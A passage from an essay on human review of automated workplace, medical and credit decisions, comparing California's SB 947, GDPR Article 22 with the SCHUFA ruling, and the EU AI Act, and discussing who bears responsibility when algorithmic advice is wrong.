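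But the law has weaknesses. It does not define "primarily", so Priya's company might claim that its software was one factor among many. Corroborating a decision is also easier than making one. A reviewer who starts from a proposed dismissal and looks for support will often find some, especially if she uses the same data. If the timecard machine failed to record an employee's arrivals, the timecards will seem to confirm that he was absent. Priya could meet the requirement on paper and still spend only 90 seconds on each case.

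Employees have some means of checking. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer that relied primarily on a system has to tell the employee so in writing, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data it used. But that notice comes with the decision, so if Priya missed a mistake, someone may lose a job before anyone corrects it.

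Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to burdening businesses that used even the most harmless tools, and feared that limits on customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers. The narrower law avoids those problems, but it does not protect an applicant whom software rejects before any human reads her letter.

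An employer who followed the enhancement-only view would not let software recommend dismissals. The software could still show Priya the attendance records and prompt her to consider whether illness or leave might explain them. Employees might be treated less consistently, since a supervisor may overlook twelve absences by a friend and dismiss someone else for six. A system that applied one rule to everybody would expose this, but software could expose it equally well just by showing the supervisor how she had treated similar cases. Less would therefore be lost by following the view here than might be lost in a hospital with a very good preference predictor.

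### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) think Article 22 could be a reason to prohibit opaque systems in medicine, though they accept that this reading is controversial.

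The right would offer very little protection if one click by Priya were enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency replied that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how the agency reached the score.

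The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. This record of refusals was more informative than the banks' procedures on human judgement, because it showed what staff did when a low score arrived. The ruling concerned an outside agency and a contract, so it is less certain to apply to a hospital's own software. The GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to clarify that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it.

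Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions cover information and authority well, but they cover time only indirectly, through the requirement for support, which an overseer with 90 seconds per case hardly has.

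Software for hiring, managing and dismissing workers generally counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating traits such as their reliability or behaviour. A program that translated personnel files would probably be exempt, while one that ranked employees by risk of absence would not.

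Summaries are harder to classify. If software reduced a 40-page file to one page and left out the employee's medical leave, it would only have prepared the case for Priya, but the omission might well decide the outcome. The developer first assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to call their products preparatory, and they may not know how customers will use them.

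These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that are already subject to EU safety rules, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules compare as follows:

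| Rule | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | A judge considers a risk score | The score may not determine the sentence, and the judge must give independent reasons |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision is solely automated, or others draw strongly on an automated score | A general prohibition, with exceptions and a right to contest |
| AI Act | A high-risk system materially influences a decision | Developers and users must provide for human oversight |
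| California's SB 947 | An employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | A ban on sole reliance, and corroboration and notice for primary reliance |

All four permit advice, including advice that amounts to a verdict, as long as a person does enough with it. In this respect they are closer to Giubilini and Savulescu's position than to the enhancement-only view.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong

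A diagnostic system would be pointless if the doctor using it had to repeat all its work. Verdicchio and Perin propose a principle of confidence, which already applies to people who work together. A surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is competent, without constant checking, unless something is clearly going wrong. Similarly, a doctor may trust an approved system for its approved purpose. If she uses it for something else, or has serious and specific doubts about its output, she has a duty to contradict it.

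Suppose a hospital's preference predictor indicates that Zack would refuse treatment, and he dies after the doctors follow it. Later everyone learns that he would have wanted to live. Several people could be responsible:

- The doctor, if Adam had told her about a recent conversation in which his father said so and she ignored him.
- The hospital's managers, if they gave her four minutes to decide, or made it clear that they expected her to follow the predictor.
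- The developers, if they knew that the predictor did badly for patients with few records and did not warn anyone.

More than one of these could be true, because one party's failure does not excuse another's. A doctor who ignored plain evidence and developers who concealed a defect can both be at fault, along with the managers. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, and the dispute about responsibility gaps starts with such cases.

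Verdicchio and Perin recognise a difficulty with their principle, which is that a doctor often has to examine a case herself before she can notice any sign that the system is wrong. If a hospital leaves her no time to do so, it cannot argue that she should have had doubts.

Compensation depends partly on product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for death, injury, property damage or data loss caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The directive would not help someone who lost only a job or a chance of probation because of bad advice, so people in courts and workplaces depend more on the rules about the decision itself.

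A more general objection to requiring human reviewers is that they may only absorb the blame. The law would then require Elish's moral crumple zone. If the law requires a signature and the company gives Priya 90 seconds, the employees are no safer, and the company has someone to blame when a dismissal turns out to be unjust. The reviewer may even make things worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded a better system. It might be more honest to let the software decide openly and make the company answer for every mistake.

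Open delegation would at least make clear who was responsible, and it may be acceptable for small, reversible matters, such as which shift someone works next week. But a dismissed employee also needs somebody who can notice that the timecard machine was broken and correct the mistake, and compensation two years later is a poor substitute for that. The objection is therefore strongest when reviewers have no real chance to refuse, and it gives companies a reason either to provide that chance or to stop pretending that reviewers have one.

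The same four questions can help decide whether the reviewer deserves blame. If Priya had the employee's file in front of her, had enough time to read it and had rejected flags before without trouble, she should answer for confirming a flag against someone on protected leave. If she had 119 more flags to clear that afternoon, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota.
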